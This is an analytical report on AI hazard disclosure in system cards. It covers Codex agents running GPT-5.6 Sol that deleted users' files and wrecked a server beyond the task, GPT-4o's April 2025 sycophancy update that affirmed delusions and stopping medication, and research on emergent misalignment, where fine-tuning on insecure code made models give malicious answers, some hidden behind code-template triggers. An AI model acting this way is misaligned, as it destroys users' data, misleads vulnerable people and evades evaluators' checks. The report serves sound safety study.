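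Two short news summaries give more detail about what followed, though they are second-hand and may be wrong in places. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (20 August 2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, stronger automatic checks on deletion commands, and further safety training.

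The new instruction is a form of cautious prompting, which OpenAI had dropped for this release. There isn't much evidence that the old prompts would have prevented the deletions. OpenAI wrote them to stop models from overwriting a user's edits, which is a different mistake from misreading $HOME, and the card has no score for Sol with the old prompts switched on.

Fixing the $HOME error also doesn't remove the wider hazard. In a later bug report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger says that Codex with a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, wrecked a Linux server it was only supposed to restart, at a cost of more than $10,000. This is one user's unconfirmed account, but it doesn't mention $HOME.

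### What the entry achieved and what it lacked

OpenAI's entry correctly identified a tendency that was getting worse, gave a realistic example, and put the general point on the first page. Because OpenAI had published it, journalists could show within days that the company had known about the hazard before release. A company that kept quiet would have escaped that criticism, so OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the entry.

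It is less clear that the entry protected anyone. The virtual machine example is on page 20 of a card with at least 79 pages, and a programmer trying a new model probably won't read that far. The decision that mattered most for Shumer's files was a permission setting in Codex, while OpenAI keeps its cards on a separate website. Shumer runs an AI company, so he is closer to the intended audience than most users, but it is unknown whether he had read the card.

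Neither passage mentions full-access mode or the sandbox, so even a careful reader wouldn't have learned which setting was dangerous. Supervision is also poor advice for this hazard, because a deletion command can do most of its damage before anyone has read it. According to Sol's account of the loss on Shumer's Mac, quoted by 鹭羽, the model found and stopped the process that was still running, but a large number of files were already gone. Supervision also removes a main reason for giving an agent a long job, which is not having to watch it.

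The entry could have been shorter and more useful if it had said, "In full-access mode, Codex can delete any file that you can delete. Keep the sandbox on, or make a backup first." OpenAI could have written that without knowing about the $HOME error.

OpenAI's statement that absolute rates remained low is also hard to use because the text gives no number, though a chart shows the level 3 results. Even a very low rate can affect people regularly if there are enough sessions. To use invented numbers, if a level 3 action happened once in 100,000 sessions and programmers ran a million sessions a day, ten people a day would have reason to object strongly. OpenAI also cautioned that its results were more a signal about risk inside the company than a direct measure of safety for customers.

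Risk also depends on how much damage bad behaviour does, which a rate doesn't measure. The same mistaken command may produce an error message inside the sandbox and destroy years of photographs outside it. An average across both settings overstates the risk for people who use the sandbox and understates it for those who don't.

Codex's default settings should have blocked the deletion of a home directory. According to OpenAI's March documentation, the agent can by default write only to the folder it is working in, must ask before editing files anywhere else, and has no network access. The hazard was therefore reasonably well controlled for people who kept the default settings, and much less so for people who had changed them. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) found that none of the reported deletions happened behind the sandbox or in the modes that require approval. This is a commentator's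 reading of public complaints, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people used each mode, but it is what one would expect if the sandbox works.

Some users had a reason for turning on full access. One person in the forum thread from March did so because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts, and then lost about 240 GB. Users will soon switch off a control that gets in the way of ordinary work. Blaming them is also hard to justify under OpenAI's own definition of level 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not anticipate. Someone who turns on full access has agreed to let the agent reach all their files, but hasn't asked it to delete them.

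### Four controls for one hazard

Warnings are generally the weakest kind of control, but the alternatives also have gaps, and the July cases show some of them.

The sandbox is a permission limit, and it would very probably have saved Shumer's files. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the Mac version uses Seatbelt, a feature of the operating system. The operating system blocks any command to delete something outside the permitted folder, whatever the model was trying to do. Like a dose limit on a pump, the sandbox works even if nobody predicted the cause of the error.

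It doesn't protect the files inside the permitted folder, where a programmer's unfinished work usually is. It also wouldn't have helped much with the virtual machines. That user wanted Sol to delete some machines, so Sol needed permission to do so, and only a limit naming machines 1, 2 and 3 would have protected machines 5, 6 and 7. For a production database, the most effective limit is withholding the password from the agent. The default block on network access may have the same effect if the database is on another computer, but many programmers need the network for other things.

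A confirmation step would have worked better for the virtual machines than for the $HOME error, because the user knew which machines they wanted to delete and would almost certainly have noticed the wrong numbers. If the agent says it has set up a temporary folder and then asks for permission to delete "$HOME", a busy programmer may well say yes. The request has to show the actual folder, such as "/Users/anna", to be of much use.

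People also stop reading approval requests that come too often. OpenAI has published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its agents. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times, while an automatic reviewer rejected only seven actions. This kind of reviewer is a sensible substitute for a tired person, although it can also make mistakes.

Training the model to ask for confirmation is not enough, because it has to recognise that an action is risky before it asks. In OpenAI's tests of whether models seek confirmation when they operate a computer, Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for confirmations in general, close to GPT-5.5. But in the $HOME cases it was apparently trying to remove a temporary folder, which isn't risky. For the same reason, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could miss the error, even though OpenAI found that Sol describes its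 planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5. Checking the command's real target, as Codex reportedly now does, is a better control because it doesn't depend on what the model believes about the folder.

OpenAI also has a reason to keep questions to a minimum. One of its tests for GPT-5.6 treats asking for permission as a fault when the task is clear and no policy requires it. That is reasonable for most tasks, since an agent that asks about everything does little on its own. But training then has to balance unnecessary questions, which take a few seconds of the user's time, against failures to ask, which can result in the loss of a database.

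A backup greatly reduces the harm from a deletion, whatever the cause, though it doesn't make the deletion less likely. Kudish recovered his files from backups. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour before Sol emptied his database, so he may have lost only an hour of data instead of the whole product. However, an agent with full access may also be able to reach a backup drive that stays plugged in, and no backup can undo the copying of login credentials, another of the incidents in OpenAI's card.

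Someone working alone is probably best protected by the sandbox and a backup that the agent can't reach, neither of which depends on having read a system card. The sandbox protects most of the computer, and the backup covers the project folder, which the sandbox leaves exposed.

### Which card applies

Suppose a programmer did want to read the right card. By late August, this had become harder than it sounds.

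The web version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) now had a heading for a change log and a new passage marked "Added August 3, 2026". The passage describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to test whether hidden instructions can hijack its models. The PDF version, dated 9 July, doesn't contain it. The passages on overwriting data and exceeding the user's intent hadn't changed since release day and didn't mention the July deletions, full-access mode or the new checks in Codex. OpenAI had dated a much smaller change in June, when it updated some charts one day after publishing the preview card, and the July card still includes that note.

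On 6 August, OpenAI published a separate card for new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), subtitled "August Updates", states that the new models "do not replace" the July versions, which people using Codex and ChatGPT Work still had. From then on, OpenAI had two models called GPT-5.6 Sol in use at the same time, which it distinguishes by month in its cards.

| Document | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Section on destructive actions |
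|---|---|---|---|
| Preview card | 26 June | Models in the limited preview | Yes |
| Full card, PDF | 9 July | July models | Yes |
| Full card, web version | 9 July, with an addition on 3 August | July models | Yes, unchanged |
| August card | 6 August | August models in ChatGPT | No |

The August card has no section on exceeding the user's intent either. The omission is fairly reasonable because OpenAI meant those versions for chat, and it explains the difference in the card's opening paragraph. But a programmer who opened Codex on 7 August and looked up the newest card for GPT-5.6 Sol would have found one for a different model, without a section on the hazard that had wiped people's files a month earlier. A link in Codex from the model's name to the card for that exact version would fix most of this.

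## GPT-4o in April 2025: a known failing that no release test covered

In late April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, without publishing a new system card. The changed model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, in some cases when they described what sounded like symptoms of psychosis. Unlike the programmers who lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol, who could have found the hazard in its system card, these users had no such warning to read.

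### What sycophancy is

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. If someone asks whether to quit a steady job to sell candles, it might praise their courage instead of asking about their savings. It may also abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, cites research in which models agreed with false mathematical statements after users primed them to.

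Training can easily produce this behaviour because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. In a 2023 study, Anthropic used 266 common misconceptions to test models that predict human preferences, and found that the models often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. Researchers had therefore documented the hazard well before OpenAI's update.

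The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, also includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic". It says a model should be a "firm sounding board" for people's ideas, not "a sponge that doles out praise".

### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished the next day, and spent the weekend watching early use and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

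OpenAI wrote that the updated model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Georgetown Law collected examples that users had posted. In one, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". When another user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. A third user reported that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger.

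The examples fit OpenAI's own description, but some of these people were probably testing how far the model would go, so the examples don't show how often it did this to someone who was really ill.

### How the changes added up

OpenAI usually develops many small changes to a model separately, tests them, and combines them into one update. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data.

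In reinforcement learning, which is part of the training, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

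An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on the thumbs signal. Training uses a weighted average of the two signals. Three teams each propose a change that cuts the main signal's weight by ten percentage points.

| Changes adopted | Weight of main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
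|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| One | 80% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Two | 70% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Three | 60% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Each team could test its own change and find that the honest answer still scored well above the flattering one. With all three changes together, the flattering answer scores higher, and training starts to push the model towards it. The real changes were more varied than in this example, and OpenAI hasn't published the weights.

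OpenAI said in an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer moments after reading it, before they could know whether they would regret acting on it a month later.

The reward signals may be only part of the explanation. A Georgetown Law brief quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The brief also notes that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

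### Why the reviews missed it

None of OpenAI's several layers of review included a test for sycophancy. The company's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.

OpenAI could easily have found a sycophancy test. Georgetown Law lists two public collections of test questions on sycophancy, one of them from Anthropic. These might not have caught the worst of the behaviour, since a model can refuse to agree with a wrong sum and still congratulate someone for stopping their medication. But a drop in the score would have given OpenAI a reason to look more closely.

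The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked at malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a weapon, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. But sycophancy mostly harms people who have no bad intentions and often haven't asked for anything forbidden. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, so a poor result would not by itself have stopped a release. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, so a personality update to a year-old model probably didn't qualify.

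OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the sycophancy. They are experienced staff who talk to each new version in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

A *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees suggests the objection was firmer. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled when tests showed that users kept coming back. The two accounts agree that people inside the company had doubts about the model and that the company gave more weight to evidence of its popularity.

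That evidence came from A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. But the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, and users are unlikely to give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that agrees with them, even if they have a delusion such as believing they are a prophet. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore pass too, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was any better.

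Willison (2025), an independent developer, comments on OpenAI's post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. He considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is fair, but it is hard to hold back an update that users like on the grounds that "it feels slightly off". A hazard list would have helped here. If testers had been given a form to fill in that listed "sycophancy", some of them might well have recognised what was bothering them.

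Georgetown Law also points to press reports that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing that month. The cuts may have mattered, but running the same tests for longer would probably have produced the same good results. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### What the 2024 card covered

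The system card that applied to GPT-4o was then more than eight months old. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, has a passage on "Anthropomorphization and emotional reliance", meaning that people may treat the model as human and come to depend on it. During early testing, OpenAI had seen users write things like "This is our last day together". It said these cases appeared benign and that it would study the potential for emotional reliance further.

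The passage includes a perceptive warning that a model able to remember details about a user may encourage "over-reliance and dependence". OpenAI later found that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

But the passage describes emotional reliance, which is an effect on the user, rather than sycophancy, which is a behavior of the model. People can come to depend on a chatbot that never flatters them, and a single sycophantic answer can persuade a first-time user to stop taking a drug. The card also links reliance mainly to GPT-4o's human-like voice, which had little to do with a change to the rewards for its answers. Reading the passage in April 2025 might have led an engineer to test how attached people become over several weeks, but it would not have led them to check whether the model praises bad ideas.

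Neither this passage nor the card's list of other known risks and limitations mentions sycophancy. The card has a table of the controls OpenAI had applied to six other risks, including unauthorised copying of voices. OpenAI reports that its system caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices in internal tests. For emotional reliance, the card gives only the plan for more study. More than 100 outside testers had worked on the model, and anthropomorphism was among the categories they covered, so the lack of a control doesn't mean that nobody had examined the risk.

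The documents meant to describe GPT-4o's risks therefore did not list sycophancy, although the card covered one of its possible effects. OpenAI knew about the behaviour and had publicly told its models to avoid it in the Model Spec. But the Spec states how a model should behave and does not report how a particular version behaves. A customer who read it in April would have got the wrong impression of the model they were using.

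### An update without a card

OpenAI publishes system cards for "big new launches". Between May 2024 and May 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the changes to be "fairly subtle". It later acknowledged that it had said too little about them in its release notes.

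About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A small change to the training can have a large effect on that many people, and the engineers may not know how large until afterwards. OpenAI now says there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to explain known limitations even when it announces minor updates.

This promise is worth having, but it would not have helped in April 2025, because OpenAI could have listed only the limitations it had recognised, and it thought it was releasing an improvement. Better release notes would mainly have helped outsiders. If OpenAI had written that it was now training on thumbs-up data, researchers who knew the literature on sycophancy could have guessed on the first day what to test for.

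### Users in distress

Restoring the old version did not end the problem, because part of it predated the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated copy of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that Sam Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

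The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases span a longer period than those few days in April and include only those that journalists could find, so they can't show how many crises there were or how many ChatGPT caused.

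Six months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people have conversations that show possible signs of distress in a given week. It also reports how often GPT-5, the next main model, gave acceptable answers in a new set of difficult test conversations, before and after an update to GPT-5. The third column below applies OpenAI's percentages to the 700 million weekly users it claimed in August 2025.

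| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 700 million users | GPT-5 test score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 50% | 97% |

The numbers are alarming, but they measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT, and OpenAI gives no comparison with people who don't use it. The three groups also overlap. Signs this rare are hard to detect, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method could change the figures a lot.

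The test scores probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health were built around cases that existing models handled badly. A model will nearly always score low on a collection of its own mistakes, and its score will rise a lot once its developer works on them.

Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers. This is a substantial improvement, though smaller than a rise from 27 to 92. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even a perfect test could not settle every case.

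OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. In May it had also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. These tests are probably the most useful result of the episode, because they apply to every later model, whether or not its users read the card.

The length of a conversation matters too. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. It also said it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was. OpenAI later built a test from long, difficult conversations and estimated that its newest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on it.

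### The lawsuits

In November 2025, people who said that ChatGPT had harmed them or their relatives asked a California court to handle eight lawsuits together. In their petition, which appears with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn people about the risks. They blame persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", among other features, for fostering dependency.

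The court granted the request, which OpenAI had supported, on 3 February 2026, when there were twelve cases. The order settles how the courts will manage the cases and makes no finding about ChatGPT. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate lawsuit against OpenAI over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. In October, eight state attorneys general also sued the company. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite sycophancy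 as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review. If the courts accept this description, much of product liability law may not apply.

Only some of this litigation can concern the April update. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the update.

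The plaintiffs and OpenAI also disagree about intent. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people dependent on it, while OpenAI describes a training mistake. According to OpenAI's account of April, it released the new version because users liked it, even though its testers had doubts. That is better evidence of poor judgement than of deliberate manipulation, although internal documents could change that assessment.

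Several of the suits claim a failure to warn. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, brought by the parents of a teenager who took his own life, claims both a failure to warn and defective design. A warning would probably do little for someone already deep in a delusion, especially if the chatbot keeps telling them they are right. It might do more for a family before the delusion starts. Habib's father told reporters that his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk.

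### Learning from real use

OpenAI's main defence is that it can't predict every problem, and that real use reveals some that tests miss. It says it had not appreciated how many people now asked ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. Much of this is true, because people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. Pump manufacturers also learned from reports of harm, and they could not replace every pump in 24 hours.

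Rare harms are particularly hard to find before release. If 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, an A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven of them. Even if the new model responded very badly to all seven, the average rating would barely change. Among hundreds of millions of users, the same percentage is more than 100,000 people, and a developer that looks for them can find them.

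But this argument fits the April update badly. Sycophancy was already a known hazard, because OpenAI's staff had discussed it, its rules discouraged it, and public tests for it existed. Real use showed that OpenAI had not checked the update for it. The company could have learned most of this from a few hundred test conversations, without involving anyone who was ill.

Real use also reveals some failures more readily than others. People post a chatbot's praise for a ridiculous business plan because it is funny, and OpenAI noticed the problem within a weekend. Someone who slowly comes to believe that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission may tell nobody. The *New York Times*, as quoted by Slashdot, wrote that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". Georgetown Law warns that subtler sycophancy will be harder to detect, and a developer that relies on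 public complaints would presumably find it after other failures.

When OpenAI learns from a failed release, it gets a better model, but the harm falls on users who didn't know they were taking part in a test. The company has proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates first. This is fairer, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and it would be wrong to recruit people in the middle of a psychotic episode. Conversations written by clinicians are a better way to cover that group, and OpenAI has since used them. A slower release would help limit the harm from problems that these tests miss. If OpenAI had stopped at one per cent of its 500 million users until the first weekend was over, about five million people would have had the sycophantic version.

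OpenAI could also have done more for the people who had already used this version of GPT-4o. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked how the company had told users that they had received the kind of answers it now considered a safety concern. OpenAI had published two blog posts. Someone who stopped taking their medication that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement would have had to come across one of them to find out.

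## Emergent misalignment: a hazard created by changing the model after release

OpenAI made the April 2025 changes to GPT-4o itself, but customers can also change a released model, usually by fine-tuning it. A law firm, for example, might train a model further on a few thousand old contracts so that new drafts follow the firm's house style. The firm then uses a model that the developer has never tested, and the system card still describes the original.

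Early in 2025, researchers found that changing how a model does one task can also greatly change its behavior on others. The firm's model might therefore change in more than how it writes contracts, which most people would not expect.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment first released in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming tasks. Each example paired an ordinary request with code that contained a security hole, with no warning or explanation. In one, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone with an account on the computer alter the copy.

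On similar tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original model rarely did. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It told one user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. In other answers it praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans.

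Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it matched human values, and the researchers counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment".

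The 20 per cent figure is probably too high as a general estimate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team chose the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is still high for a chatbot that people ask for advice.

### What the comparison models showed

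Betley's team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of requests answered with secure code. That model showed no misalignment, so training on code is not enough to cause the problem. They trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a computer security class. This model gave almost no misaligned answers either. The team hypothesizes that the apparent intention matters more than the code. Giving someone insecure code is malicious when they are a beginner who isn't told about the flaws, but not when they are a teacher who asked for a flawed example.

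The teaching result holds less well in GPT-4.1. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching examples, then put the test questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, but almost never when they asked the questions without that message. For GPT-4o, the figure with the class message was 0.3 per cent.

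For comparison, the team also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied but did not become broadly malicious. The insecure-code model became broadly malicious but still refused most harmful requests. A customer who checked whether the insecure-code model would still refuse to help build a weapon would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

Betley's team say in the paper's supplementary notes that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour, and that machine-learning researchers generally found it surprising.

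### Why a narrow fault spreads

Owain Evans, who led the project, gave a simple explanation in a talk (Evans, 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*). A well-meaning assistant is very unlikely to slip a security hole into someone's code, but a malicious one might. Training can therefore make insecure code more likely by making the assistant slightly more malicious at each step. The model could fit the training data by becoming malicious only when writing code, but none of the 6,000 examples rewards good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing in the training stops the malicious behaviour from spreading to other tasks.

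In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a change inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then turned each one up to see its effect.

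The researchers gave the name "toxic persona" to the feature with the strongest effect, which normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

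*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil character. The researchers compared how the original model represents a test question internally with how it represents the training examples. The closer the two were, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that they simply instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. The effect also fell by about half when the researchers rewrote examples of advice as code, or code as advice, and kept the content the same.

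These findings conflict less than the paper's title suggests, because fine-tuning could strengthen a bad-character feature mostly for questions that resemble the training data. Li's results are stronger evidence against a universal repair. Other researchers had proposed removing a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that they thought was much the same in every affected model. Li's team identified this pattern in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

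### How well repairs work

Wang's team found a repair that seemed to need little training. They trained the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each. Afterwards, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

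The speed of recovery may depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repaired a smaller model with 40 examples of sound financial advice, then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the fast recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model, so this doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, but the figure of 35 steps is not a reliable basis for planning.

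A repair can also hide the fault, which is more serious. Dubiński's team trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, or on insecure code first and harmless conversations afterwards, then asked them the eight questions in two ways. In one, the team used a system prompt to tell the model to answer inside a code template, which resembles the insecure-code examples.

| How the team trained GPT-4o | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, code template |
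|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

The repair in the last row removed most of the misalignment, leaving 0.41 per cent of answers misaligned, or about one in 250. Mixing was much less effective. A customer who tested the first model with plain questions would have passed it, although more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned in a format that a software product might easily use.

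How much bad data seems tolerable also depends on the test. Wang's team found that 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure before their ordinary tests showed even mild misalignment, and few companies have a code base that bad. For health advice, 25 per cent was enough. But when Dubiński's team tested with the code template, they still found misaligned answers with only 5 per cent of the examples insecure. Wang's team had seen the toxic persona feature rise at 5 per cent too, although their tests found no misalignment, so the feature may be a better warning than the tests.

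### How many models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They also trained twelve open models twice each, and it appeared in both runs for only two of them, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three others showed it in one run. In most affected cases, the model learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem with a small loss of performance.

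Betley's team had doubted that early stopping would help, based on a model with 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein's larger study is better evidence on this point, but the benefit it found doesn't extend to every subject. When they trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all twelve became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing much of what the models were meant to learn.

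A benchmark from November 2026 covers newer models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaves at rate *b* before fine-tuning and rate *a* after it, the score is (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that it has used up. A model that went from 60 to 77 per cent on deception would score 0.425. Five of the eight models show the range:

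| Model | All behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, changed least overall, which is encouraging, though Qwen3.8's score may be partly due to its unusual design, which the fine-tuning method may have barely affected. Size made no clear difference, unlike in Schreiber and Goldstein's results. The more useful finding is that a single overall score can mislead. Gemma-4's makes it look nearly safe but hides its poor result on deception. Training on the insecure-code examples led to no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in these models on average, yet the same models became more discriminatory.

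### What a system card could have listed

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card six months before anyone reported emergent misalignment, so the card could not have listed it. More diligence would probably not have helped, since specialists were surprised too. Sycophancy was different, because OpenAI's staff had already discussed it. A vaguer warning was possible, because researchers had shown by 2023 that fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. But that warning would have led customers to test whether the model still refused such requests, and the insecure-code model mostly did.

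Developers have not had this excuse since February 2025. The insecure-code examples, the eight questions and the code for the newer benchmark are all public. A developer can fine-tune its own model on several of these datasets before release and publish what changes. It must repeat this for each model, because the results vary so much that an entry copied from the previous model's card would be close to a guess.

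Testing only the original model doesn't show how it will behave after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which models that began with different training data all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, though they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

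### New prompts, tools and memory

Customers can also create hazards without retraining the model. The code template that brought out GPT-4o's misaligned answers was a system prompt, which a business can rewrite in a minute.

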